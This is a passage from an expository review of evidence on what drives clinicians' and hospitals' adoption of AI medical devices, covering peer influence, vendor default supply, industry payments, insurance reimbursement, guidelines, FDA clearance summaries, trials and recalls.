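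The sample may also have been too small to detect a real effect of colleagues. The estimate of 0.53 means that full exposure multiplied the odds by 1.7. A rough calculation from the published fit statistics puts the plausible range for this multiplier between about 0.7 and 4, so the data are compatible with either no contagion or substantial contagion. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it, so strong advertising at the first stage could hide a weaker influence of colleagues at the second.

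Their reasons for expecting little contagion also apply poorly to many AI devices, because a radiologist often cannot tell that quickly whether an alert was correct.

### Designs that identify the influence of colleagues better

Van den Bulte later co-authored a study that did find contagion. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) examined how physicians in three cities adopted a new drug and found that colleagues influenced adoption after accounting for marketing. The size of the effect depended on how much the colleagues used the drug and on whether the physician regarded herself as an opinion leader. If volume of use also matters for AI programs, the number of colleagues who have tried one would be a poor measure of influence, because some may have opened it only once.

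Agha and Molitor (2018), in *The Local Influence of Pioneer Investigators on Technology Adoption*, addressed the problem of similar tastes by comparing 21 new cancer drugs. They examined whether patients were more likely to receive a drug in the region where the lead investigator of its clinical trial worked. A region whose oncologists are eager to try new drugs should use more of all of them, whereas an investigator's influence should mainly increase use of the drug whose trial she led.

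For example, suppose 15% of eligible patients nationally receive a typical new drug, but 20% do in one region. If 25% of eligible patients in that region receive a drug whose trial a local physician led, the region's general enthusiasm for new drugs accounts for five of the ten extra percentage points, and the other five are the investigator's estimated influence.

Agha and Molitor found that patients in the lead investigator's region were initially 36% more likely to receive the drug. The design rules out regional tastes more convincingly than sales effort, since a manufacturer knows where its investigators work and might promote the drug harder there. Local hospitals may also have gained experience with the drug during the trial.

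Another approach is to follow doctors who change jobs, because a surgeon who moves to another hospital gets new colleagues but keeps her training and temperament. *Innovation Diffusion Among Coworkers*, by Barrenho, Gautier and colleagues, used such moves in 15 years of data on English NHS surgeons' adoption of a complex surgical technique. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's connections to peers raised adoption by 16%. Some influential surgeons sped up the technique's spread and others slowed it. Adoption by peers had more effect on less experienced surgeons.

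This is probably a better guide to AI devices than tetracycline, because surgeons have to learn a complex technique and colleagues can teach it. But a surgeon may move to a hospital because it already offers the operation she wants to perform, and the new hospital may have better equipment as well as different colleagues.

*The Diffusion of a Medical Innovation* (Burke, Fournier and Prasad, 2007) studied the use of the coronary stent, a tube that holds a heart artery open, in Florida after the FDA approved it in 1995. Over the next six years, doctors differed considerably in when they adopted stents and how much they used them. A single national approval date cannot explain those differences, so Burke and colleagues examined whether the presence of prominent physicians in the local group could.

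### The missing study of AI devices

No published study appears to have traced the use of an AI medical device through a network of clinicians, so there is no estimate from adoption data of how much one clinician's use increases a colleague's.

Such a study would be hard to do with the usual sources. Prescription records identify the doctor who chose a drug, but a hospital usually buys imaging software for a whole department, and all its radiologists receive it on the same day. Insurance claims help little when a device isn't billed separately. The software's logs would be the most useful records because they show who opened an alert and when, but hospitals and vendors usually hold them.

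Researchers could try to separate colleagues' influence from sales effort by studying radiologists who move between hospitals that have the same program with the same settings, but where staff at one open its alerts far more often. If a newcomer's habits became more like those of her new colleagues, the change would be difficult to attribute to the purchase, because she had the same software before the move. Researchers would still need to know whether the vendor had trained staff at one hospital more recently than at the other.

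### AI that arrives with the record system

A vendor can also increase the use of its AI through default supply, which doesn't require persuading anyone that the product is worth having. For example, doctors may use a prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it appears in the patient record they already have open.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI, which estimates things such as a patient's risk of sepsis or of returning to hospital. Of those hospitals, 74% had models from the supplier of their record system, 68% had models from other companies and 55% had developed their own, with many using more than one source.

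Hospitals with a record system from Epic, the market leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals with other systems, after adjustment for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same difference in earlier data, 20.6 points for customers of leading record vendors.

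Among hospitals that already used predictive AI, Epic's customers were 39 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to have models from their record supplier, but no more likely to have models from other companies or to have developed their own. This fits default supply better than general enthusiasm for AI, which should also have raised their use of other companies' models. The comparison isn't perfect, because a hospital with a less helpful record supplier may need unusual enthusiasm to use predictive AI at all, so the non-Epic hospitals compared here may be keener on AI than non-Epic hospitals generally.

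The survey did not ask why hospitals chose their models. Some may have compared several products and preferred Epic's, while others may have found a rival product too difficult to connect. Richwine and colleagues also mention suggestions that health-record suppliers can restrict or ease the use of other companies' AI. If connection problems or a supplier's influence determined the choice, a clinician who assumes that her hospital picked the best available model would be giving its decision too much weight.

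These results apply only partly to AI medical devices. MedTech Dive noted that an earlier national study of predictive models did not show how many were medical devices. AI for interpreting medical images is a closer match, but it is supplied differently. In the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals used it, and 73% of those got it only from sources other than their record supplier. Companies that supply scanners or image archives could also provide AI by default, but the survey did not list them separately.

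### Hospitals that adopt together

Hospitals in the same group raise the same problem as the two radiology departments, but on a larger scale. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, used the same 2025 survey to count hospitals that used AI both inside and outside their record system. Members of a hospital group were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to do so than independent hospitals, depending on the type of AI. Ten hospitals in a group may have adopted a model because their head office signed one contract. An analysis that treated this as ten separate decisions would mistake the effect of the contract for hospitals copying one another.

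Competition could also spread AI, if hospitals buy it to keep up with their neighbours. Chen and Yan expected less AI in areas where a few hospitals treat most of the patients, because those hospitals have fewer rivals, but they found no consistent relationship. Their measure counted hospitals with the same owner as competitors, so it may have overstated competition in some areas.

### How many hospitals test the models

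Default supply matters less if hospitals check what they receive. In the earlier national study, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported that these hospitals also tended to have more money, which may explain why they tested more.

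Testing has become more common. Huang and colleagues found that the share of adopting hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that evaluated them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. Hospitals reported these figures themselves and could count a brief check as an evaluation.

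Hospitals have good reason to do their own checks. Researchers in Michigan found flaws in Epic's sepsis model, although the company disputed their findings. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described a review of the documentation for Epic's models. Most of the models followed the dozen most common recommendations about what developers should disclose, but they met barely 40% of the 220 recommendations in the 15 guidelines reviewed.

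### Payments from device makers to physicians

Payments to individual physicians are closer to persuasion. US law requires manufacturers to disclose them in a public database called Open Payments. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, matched this database to the FDA's list of AI devices. From 2017 to 2023, companies paid 46,315 clinicians $59.3 million, excluding research funding, an average of about $1,280 each over the seven years. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, but was still about 1% of all device payments in 2023.

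Almost all recipients had accepted food or drink. Most individual payments were small, and a few large ones raised the averages.

| Specialty | Total, 2017–2023 | Share of Medicare physicians paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | $7.7 million | 30.9% | $65 |
| Cardiac electrophysiology | $7.3 million | 74.9% | $21 |
| Cardiology | $6.6 million | 34.4% | $21 |
| Diagnostic radiology | $5.1 million | 7.6% | $48 |
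| Ophthalmology | $0.3 million | 0.2% | $47 |

About three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, yet fewer than one in twelve radiologists received a payment connected with an AI device. Direct payments are therefore unlikely to be the main reason radiologists use AI, though a few paid radiologists could influence their colleagues or a purchasing committee. Payments were far more widespread in cardiac electrophysiology, which treats disorders of heart rhythm. Biosense Webster made 82.5% of the payments there by value. Some products on the FDA's list are large pieces of equipment with AI built in, so a payment connected with one of them, such as a lunch, may have had little to do with its AI.

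In a separate analysis reported by Psychiatric News, David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues found a similar total: $61.1 million in general payments, plus $59.1 million for research. They could link payments to only 79 of 846 devices, which they attributed partly to gaps in the disclosure rules and to companies not following them consistently. Bergman and colleagues, who found payments from 95 of 390 companies, think most of the others really paid nobody, because makers of authorised devices clearly fall under the law. But when they audited a random sample of devices, their method had found 78% of the matches it should have, so the analysis also missed some payments that were in the database.

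Nguyen and colleagues warned that financial relationships "may exert significant influence" on decisions to adopt devices, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023*. Neither they nor Bergman and colleagues could test this for AI. Bergman's team had no data on which clinicians used the devices, so it could not compare paid physicians with unpaid ones.

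Researchers have made that comparison for other devices. Bergman and colleagues cite studies in which physicians were substantially more likely to use implants from manufacturers that had paid them. Medical Xpress' *Industry gifts may influence which cardiac device is used* (2024) describes research on payments to cardiologists from the maker of a heart pump. Even in these studies, the direction of influence can be uncertain, because a company may pay physicians who already like its product to train others. A surgeon also has more say over which implant she uses than a radiologist has over software her hospital installed.

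For AI devices, the dates in Open Payments could help separate these explanations if hospitals disclosed when they bought and switched on each product. Meals in the months before a purchase would suggest an attempt to persuade, while meals that began only after installation would more likely have accompanied training. A study that ignored the dates would count both as evidence that payments increase use.

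## What happened to use after guidelines, payment and accreditation

Insurers can influence the use of AI on a much larger scale than manufacturers who buy doctors meals, because insurers can pay for a device's use on every patient. Guideline panels can recommend a device, and accrediting bodies can set conditions for using it. Records from before and after these decisions show whether use changed, but several decisions often come at about the same time, so it can be hard to tell which one caused the change.

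### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to check. In June 1998 the FDA (1998) announced that it had approved the first such system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. An expert advisory panel had recommended approval. Radiologists read the films as usual, then switched on the system and looked again at the areas it had marked. In studies before approval, this raised the number of cancers radiologists found from about 80 in 100 to almost 88.

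Despite the approval and the promising result, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes this growth to the payment, and says Medicare introduced it because low fees had led to a shortage of radiologists who read mammograms.

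The timing supports that explanation, but clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography. The first ImageChecker had to scan each film with a laser before a computer could analyse it, a step that digital machines made unnecessary. CAD would therefore probably have spread somewhat even without the extra payment. Its use also kept growing for years after 2002. Vijay Rao and colleagues examined Medicare claims in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), and Ridley's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* reported that they found a 91% increase in CAD use between 2004 and 2008.

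### Use after the negative studies

Evidence against CAD began to appear while its use was still growing. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied community mammography clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists' readings were less accurate with CAD. A second study, published in 2011, found that CAD led radiologists to recall more women for further tests but did not help them detect a larger share of cancers.

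The largest study, published in 2015 and covered by MDedge, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Among the radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD, although the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 97% of the odds without it. The study did not randomize the use of CAD, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But a study of this size should have shown some improvement if CAD increased detection as much as the studies before approval suggested.

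In *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017), researchers expected clinics to give up CAD in response to such findings. They found clinics in the FDA's database of certified mammography facilities, then telephoned them or searched online to learn whether they used CAD. Radiology Business reported that the share of digital facilities with CAD was 91.4% in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. In 2015 Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD.

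Use of CAD may not have declined because clinics that already owned the software would have lost income by switching it off. Radiologists may also have feared blame. With nine in ten facilities using CAD, a radiologist who stopped using it and then missed a cancer might have found that decision hard to defend. An informational cascade, in which clinics copy each other, explains the lack of decline less well, because those clinics should have reconsidered quickly once unfavourable evidence became public.

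The facility survey also cannot show whether radiologists acted on CAD's marks, so CAD could have lost much of its influence on diagnosis while these percentages stayed the same.

Experience with CAD might also affect radiologists' attitudes to newer software. The researchers who ran the American choice experiment on mammography AI suggested this, according to Allegretto in *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*.

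### Autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease

The FDA authorised LumineticsCore, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018, when it was called IDx-DR. In the main trial of 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

Early buyers of IDx-DR had no billing code for it. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *CPT code for New Technology IDx-DR* (2019) advised practices to charge only for the technical part of ordinary retinal photography, because the device, not a doctor, interpreted the image. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family physicians, put Medicare's 2019 fee for that part at $38.35 and the price of the camera at $15,000 to $22,000. At that fee, a practice would have needed roughly 390 to 570 examinations to recover the camera's price, without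 counting staff time or the company's charge for each analysis.

In June 2019 an American Medical Association (AMA) panel accepted a new code for the test in Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes American doctors use to bill insurers. The Academy had submitted the code with support from the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, according to the company's announcement, *New CPT code for Automated Point-of-care Retinal Imaging* (2019). Because the specialty society and the vendor were working together, it makes little sense to treat their influence on later use as separate.

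Next, the American Diabetes Association supported autonomous AI for the diabetic eye examination for the first time in its 2020 standards of care, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022). Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device, so this is partly a vendor's account of endorsements of its own product. The paper also describes a change to HEDIS, a set of quality measures for American health plans. The AI test began to count towards one of these measures, the share of members with diabetes who have had an eye examination. This gave health plans a reason to encourage the test, whatever individual doctors thought of it.

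Medicare proposed to pay for the test in August 2020, and Digital Diagnostics promoted the proposal and the HEDIS change together in *Historic Proposed CMS Rule Will Allow First-Ever Reimbursement of Autonomous AI* (2020). The billing code took effect in January 2021, but Medicare at first let the regional contractors that process its claims set the price. In November 2021 it announced the first national payment for the test in doctors' offices, according to Digital Diagnostics (2021). The rate was about $45. The insurer Anthem had negotiated a higher median rate of $127.81 in California and New York, according to *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

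### Low use despite broad support

By the end of 2021 the device had the support of a regulator, a specialty society, a diabetes guideline, a quality measure and the largest public insurer. Yet Wu and colleagues found only 15,097 claims for such tests between January 2021 and June 2023 in a database they estimated to hold about 40% of all US claims. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The manufacturer has reported installing its device in over 1,000 clinics, but that figure does not show how many patients each clinic tests.

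Mammography clinics could add CAD to an examination they already performed. A family practice that buys the eye test has to find room for a camera, train someone to use it and photograph patients it would otherwise have referred elsewhere. Wu and colleagues cite an argument that clinics may lose money on every patient they test this way. So a doctor could accept the diabetes association's advice and still have good reason not to buy the device.

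The claims cannot show how much the new code increased use. Until 2021, practices that followed the Academy's advice billed the AI test as ordinary retinal photography. Claims for AI tests therefore started from zero when the code took effect, even though some clinics were already using the device. Claims would have risen sharply even if those clinics had used it no more than before.

### What insurance claims can count

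Wu and colleagues made the first broad attempt to measure the use of AI devices from insurance claims. They found 32 billing codes specific to AI, covering 16 procedures, and searched for them in 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only four of the procedures had more than 1,000 claims, and two had none. HeartFlow's test, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries, accounted for 67,306 claims, more than all the others combined. The median code was only about a year old.

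The count left out much of radiology, the field with the most authorised devices. Hospitals usually bill for AI-assisted scans under the same codes as other scans, so the claims do not show whether a radiologist used AI. The mammography code, for example, does not distinguish current AI from the computer-aided detection software of the 1990s. A hospital can use triage software every day without that use appearing in the count.

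Some of the codes are also temporary. The AMA assigns these Category III codes to emerging services and Category I codes to established ones. AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* explains that claims under temporary codes build up the evidence that insurers and the AMA's panel consult before a service can move to Category I. But most AI services with temporary codes had no national Medicare price when Wu and colleagues wrote. A vendor may therefore be unable to secure reliable payment until its product is widely used, which may itself depend on reliable payment.

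Wu and colleagues found AI claims in 71% of postal areas with an academic hospital and in 9% of those without one. After adjustment for income and urban location, the odds were about 17 times as high in areas with an academic hospital. However, they counted an area as using AI after a single claim, and an area with a large teaching hospital has many more patients whose care could lead to one. Academic hospitals also tend to have more money, more specialised scanners and more research projects. The difference therefore doesn't show that influential professors increased use.

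### Later counts

Use has grown quickly since 2018, but from a very low level. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted AI services for adults with commercial insurance. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone and colleagues, 2024) counted only the HeartFlow test, among patients in traditional Medicare. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reported a study of services that radiologists had billed to Medicare. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the consultancy Manatt, included Medicare patients in private plans as well as those in traditional Medicare.

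| Count | What it covers | 2018 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AI services, commercial insurance | 335 | 6,939 (2023) |
| Zink and colleagues | HeartFlow test, traditional Medicare | 1,083 | 12,363 (2022) |
| Morton | AI services billed by radiologists, Medicare | 1,507 | 53,586 (2023) |
| Manatt | AI services, all Medicare | 4,135 | 157,956 (2023) |

Part of the growth in three of these counts comes from new codes, because a service without a code in 2018 could not be counted that year. The number of codes is still rising. Serif Health's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, a company blog post, listed 48 codes for 21 groups of procedures in March 2026.

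The services also remain rare. Zhang and colleagues found that 8,272 of about 16 million eligible patients had received one, or roughly 5 in every 10,000. The HeartFlow test made up three-quarters of the services.

The late-2023 jump in Manatt's total may have come from a Mayo Clinic trial of AI for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, rather than from a general change in doctors' attitudes. In Minnesota, where the clinic has its headquarters, nearly 13,000 of every million Medicare patients received an AI service that year, compared with 136 in Vermont. The electrocardiogram code was less than a year old but was already the second most used AI code in Medicare for the whole period.

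Payment may not fully explain radiologists' use of AI. Medicare refused to pay for 68% of the AI services that radiologists billed in 2023. The published totals imply that it refused only about 22% between 2019 and 2022, when radiologists billed far fewer services. The largest increase therefore came mostly from services that Medicare did not pay for. Radiologists may have expected Medicare to pay, or their hospitals may have bought the software for other reasons. The claims data do not include the reasons for refusal, and they end too early to show whether radiologists stopped using services that Medicare would not cover.

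### A guideline and a payment at the same time

The HeartFlow test shows how hard it is to separate a professional body's influence from an insurer's. In their 2021 guideline on chest pain, American cardiology societies listed it as appropriate for some patients. In November 2021 Medicare set a national rate of $930.34 for the test in doctors' offices, and it extended payment to those offices in 2022. If cardiologists ordered more of these tests in 2022, they could have been following the guideline, responding to the payment or both.

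Zink and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how payment affected use. The number of hospitals billing Medicare for the test rose from 66 in 2018 to 323 in 2022. But by the end of 2022, with both a guideline and a payment in place, only 17% of hospitals that performed the type of CT scan the test requires had billed for it at any time in those five years. The hospitals that billed were larger and more often profitable than those that didn't, and a fifth of them submitted two-thirds of the claims.

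New evidence can also appear around the same time as a guideline. A successful trial may persuade a guideline panel, an insurer and individual doctors within the same year, so use would rise after the guideline even if no doctor had read it.

The early prices for the diabetic eye test provide a better way to isolate the effect of payment. In 2021 American doctors all had access to the same diabetes guideline, but Medicare's payment for the test varied by region. The American Academy of Ophthalmology complained in *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* that two contractors were paying nearly twice as much as Kentucky's. The national price then removed most of these differences.

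Comparing regions could help estimate how much the higher payment increased testing, but researchers do not appear to have done this with real claims. In an invented example, clinics in a low-price region tested 2 of every 1,000 patients with diabetes in 2021, and 7 after the national price raised their payment. In another region, where the price hardly changed, the number rose from 4 to 6. That increase of 2 estimates what would have happened anyway, as doctors heard more about the device and its endorsements. The first region's increase was 5, so the higher payment would account for about 3 additional tests per 1,000 patients. Researchers would need to check that the manufacturer had not sent more sales staff to the first region once the price went up.

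### Colonoscopy and the panels that disagreed

Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They miss about 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. AI software can analyse the video during the examination and alert the doctor to a possible growth.

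Unlike CAD for mammography, this software has been tested in dozens of randomised trials. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that combined 44 of these trials. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The benefit varies between products. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combined 48 trials, three products increased the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 26%, 18% and 15%.

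Some trials found no such benefit. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without it. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* includes a trial of 1,399 people in which doctors found adenomas in 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without it. These doctors already found adenomas in more than half of their patients, so the software had less room to improve detection. It did help all but the most experienced doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are easy to overlook.

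Expert panels drew different conclusions from this evidence. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* came out of a meeting in December 2023. Its panel agreed that AI had been shown to improve adenoma detection and gave both the evidence and the recommendation the highest grade. About 74% of voters chose the strongest of five levels of agreement. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association's panel made no recommendation for or against the software, while an international panel writing in the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use.

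The panels were partly answering different questions. The Asia-Pacific statement was about finding adenomas, which the trials measured directly. A panel that wants to know whether AI prevents cancer or death has much less evidence, because adenomas take years to become cancerous and the trials were shorter than that. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the additional adenomas were tiny and that gains in finding advanced ones were smaller or inconsistent. Finding more growths can also lead to unnecessary removals and more frequent follow-up examinations.

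A panel can accept every trial result and still advise against the software if it gives these burdens more weight than a possible reduction in cancer. The American panel left that judgement open. A gastroenterologist whose department misses many adenomas might reasonably decide differently from one whose colleagues already find most of them.

Most respondents to the French survey said they would wait for guidelines or scientific evidence. Gastroenterologists who do this would not know what to do here, because they could find a panel to support almost any decision. They might instead follow the view of their national society or head of department.

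There appear to be no published figures on whether hospitals bought or used less of this software after the 2025 recommendations. American insurance claims may not provide them, because none of the 16 procedures that Wu and colleagues identified was for colonoscopy. But the lack of a separate payment would make it easier to isolate the effect of a guideline. Researchers could use the software's logs to compare hospitals' use before and after each recommendation, in countries whose doctors mostly follow different panels. They would also have to record when hospitals replaced their colonoscopy equipment, because new equipment may come with the AI already installed.

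### Programmes for hospitals that use AI

Such guidelines judge a type of device, but professional and accrediting bodies have also begun to advise hospitals on managing AI in general. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The ACR and the AMA have their own programmes.

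| Programme | What it covers | What a hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| ACR's ARCH-AI | Oversight, an inventory of AI tools, testing before use and monitoring | Recognition as a centre that follows these practices |
| ACR's Assess-AI | Data on how imaging AI performs at participating sites | Reports that allow comparison with other sites |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Policies, patient privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of problems and training | Voluntary advice |
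| AMA governance toolkit | Assigning responsibility, writing policies, assessing vendors and overseeing tools | Voluntary advice |

None of these programmes certifies that a particular device is accurate. A radiologist at a centre with ARCH-AI recognition knows that her employer has committed to testing and monitoring its software, but she would still have to ask what the tests found. Recognition could nevertheless help clinicians who, like the Singapore doctors, rely on their institution's safeguards.

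The Joint Commission potentially has the most power of these bodies, because losing accreditation can threaten a hospital's Medicare income. But the 2025 guidance was voluntary, and the Commission said the certification to follow would be too. If it made these practices a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have to comply even if their clinicians found the advice unconvincing.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these programmes changes the use of AI. Comparing members with other hospitals would be misleading, because a hospital that applies for recognition as an AI centre probably already uses a lot of AI. Researchers could instead compare hospitals that joined early with similar ones that joined a year or two later, measuring use while only the early group belonged.

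They would also need to decide what counts as success, because a programme that works could reduce a hospital's use of AI. For example, a hospital that begins to monitor its software properly may find that one product gives too many false alarms and switch it off.

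## What FDA clearance shows and how clinicians read it

Unlike the programmes for hospitals, FDA clearance applies to a particular device. A radiologist can conclude from clearance that FDA specialists reviewed the device and found it substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Whether she can conclude much more depends on the evidence the manufacturer submitted. Most of that evidence is confidential, but researchers have now read many of the FDA's public summaries.

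### What the public summaries contain

Salih and colleagues downloaded 1,105 summaries for AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2021 and 2025. They searched them by computer for words such as "robustness", "bias" and "usability". Seven researchers then read the matching passages and judged whether each contained real evidence or only mentioned the subject. They scored each summary yes or no on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on trustworthy AI in healthcare.

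The study's percentages are based on only 519 summaries. They exclude another 586 that contained no relevant evidence, which makes the summaries look more informative than they are. The last column of this table gives percentages for all 1,105.

| Principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, or tests on images acquired in different ways | 57.6% | 27.1% |
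| Universality | Tests at several institutions, on several makes of equipment or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians, or tests of how the device fits their work | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Separate results for different groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Records of the data and of changes to the software | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighting the parts of an image behind a result | 3.5% | 1.6% |

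No summary contained evidence on all six principles. Even among the 519, 128 had no evidence on any of them, so about 65% of all the summaries had none.

Universality is probably the most useful principle to a hospital because it covers tests at more than one site. But a summary could also meet this principle by reporting tests on several makes of scanner, so the share of summaries with data from several hospitals may be lower than the table's figure.

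The summaries rarely describe the patients either. Salih and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 devices, which found that patients' race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of the validation datasets. Age was missing from 81.6% of the reports. A children's hospital would often be unable to tell from the summary whether anyone had tested the device on children.

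Between 2021 and 2025, the share of the scored summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles hardly changed.

These figures describe what a clinician can check for herself. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA's reviewers may have seen much more in the confidential submission, so testing that is missing from the summary may still have been done.

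### Trials in patients

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, which researchers plan in advance and run on new patients rather than on stored scans, the other common way to test a device.

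epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, gives more detail. Manufacturers ran 94% of the trials. Most trials measured accuracy or something similar, and nearly three-quarters had fewer than 500 patients. Researchers had tested only three devices on outcomes that patients experience directly, such as death or readmission to hospital. The count leaves out any tests that manufacturers never made public.

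A trial of patient outcomes would not make sense for every device. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a substantial share of authorisations are now for AI built into imaging equipment. For software that sharpens MRI scans, showing that the image is accurate may be enough. The lack of outcome data matters more for triage software, which helps patients only if radiologists act on its alerts.

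Two cleared devices for the same task may also give different results. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that the FDA compares a new device with its predicate, not its current competitors. If a hospital switches from one cleared program to another, a cardiologist could see a patient's plaque measurement change even though the plaque has not.

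### Recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. A recall does not always take a product out of use, since the manufacturer may be able to correct it on site.

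Manufacturers began 43.4% of these recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this difference may arise because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall. But Lee and colleagues also allowed for the shorter history of newer devices, and estimated that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. By these estimates, the risk in the first year is about twice the yearly risk over the next two.

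Devices whose summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly.

Hardware could be another explanation. Large companies sell scanners with AI built in, and a scanner has many parts that can fail. Its manufacturer may also have less reason to describe a clinical test in the summary. The analysis adjusted for specialty, year of clearance and type of company, but not for whether the product included hardware. Twenty-seven of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, and software alone is unlikely to have caused most of them.

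A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, meaning no difference. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall, which is more than this estimate can support. Their sample included implants and other hardware as well as standalone software.

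The small number of recalls is only weak evidence that the other devices work well, because somebody has to notice a fault before the manufacturer can recall the product. The Radiological Society of North America warned the FDA in a letter (RSNA, 2026) that imaging AI can fail silently, for example by missing a finding. If the radiologist misses it too, the fault may go unreported.

### Marketing that goes beyond the clearance

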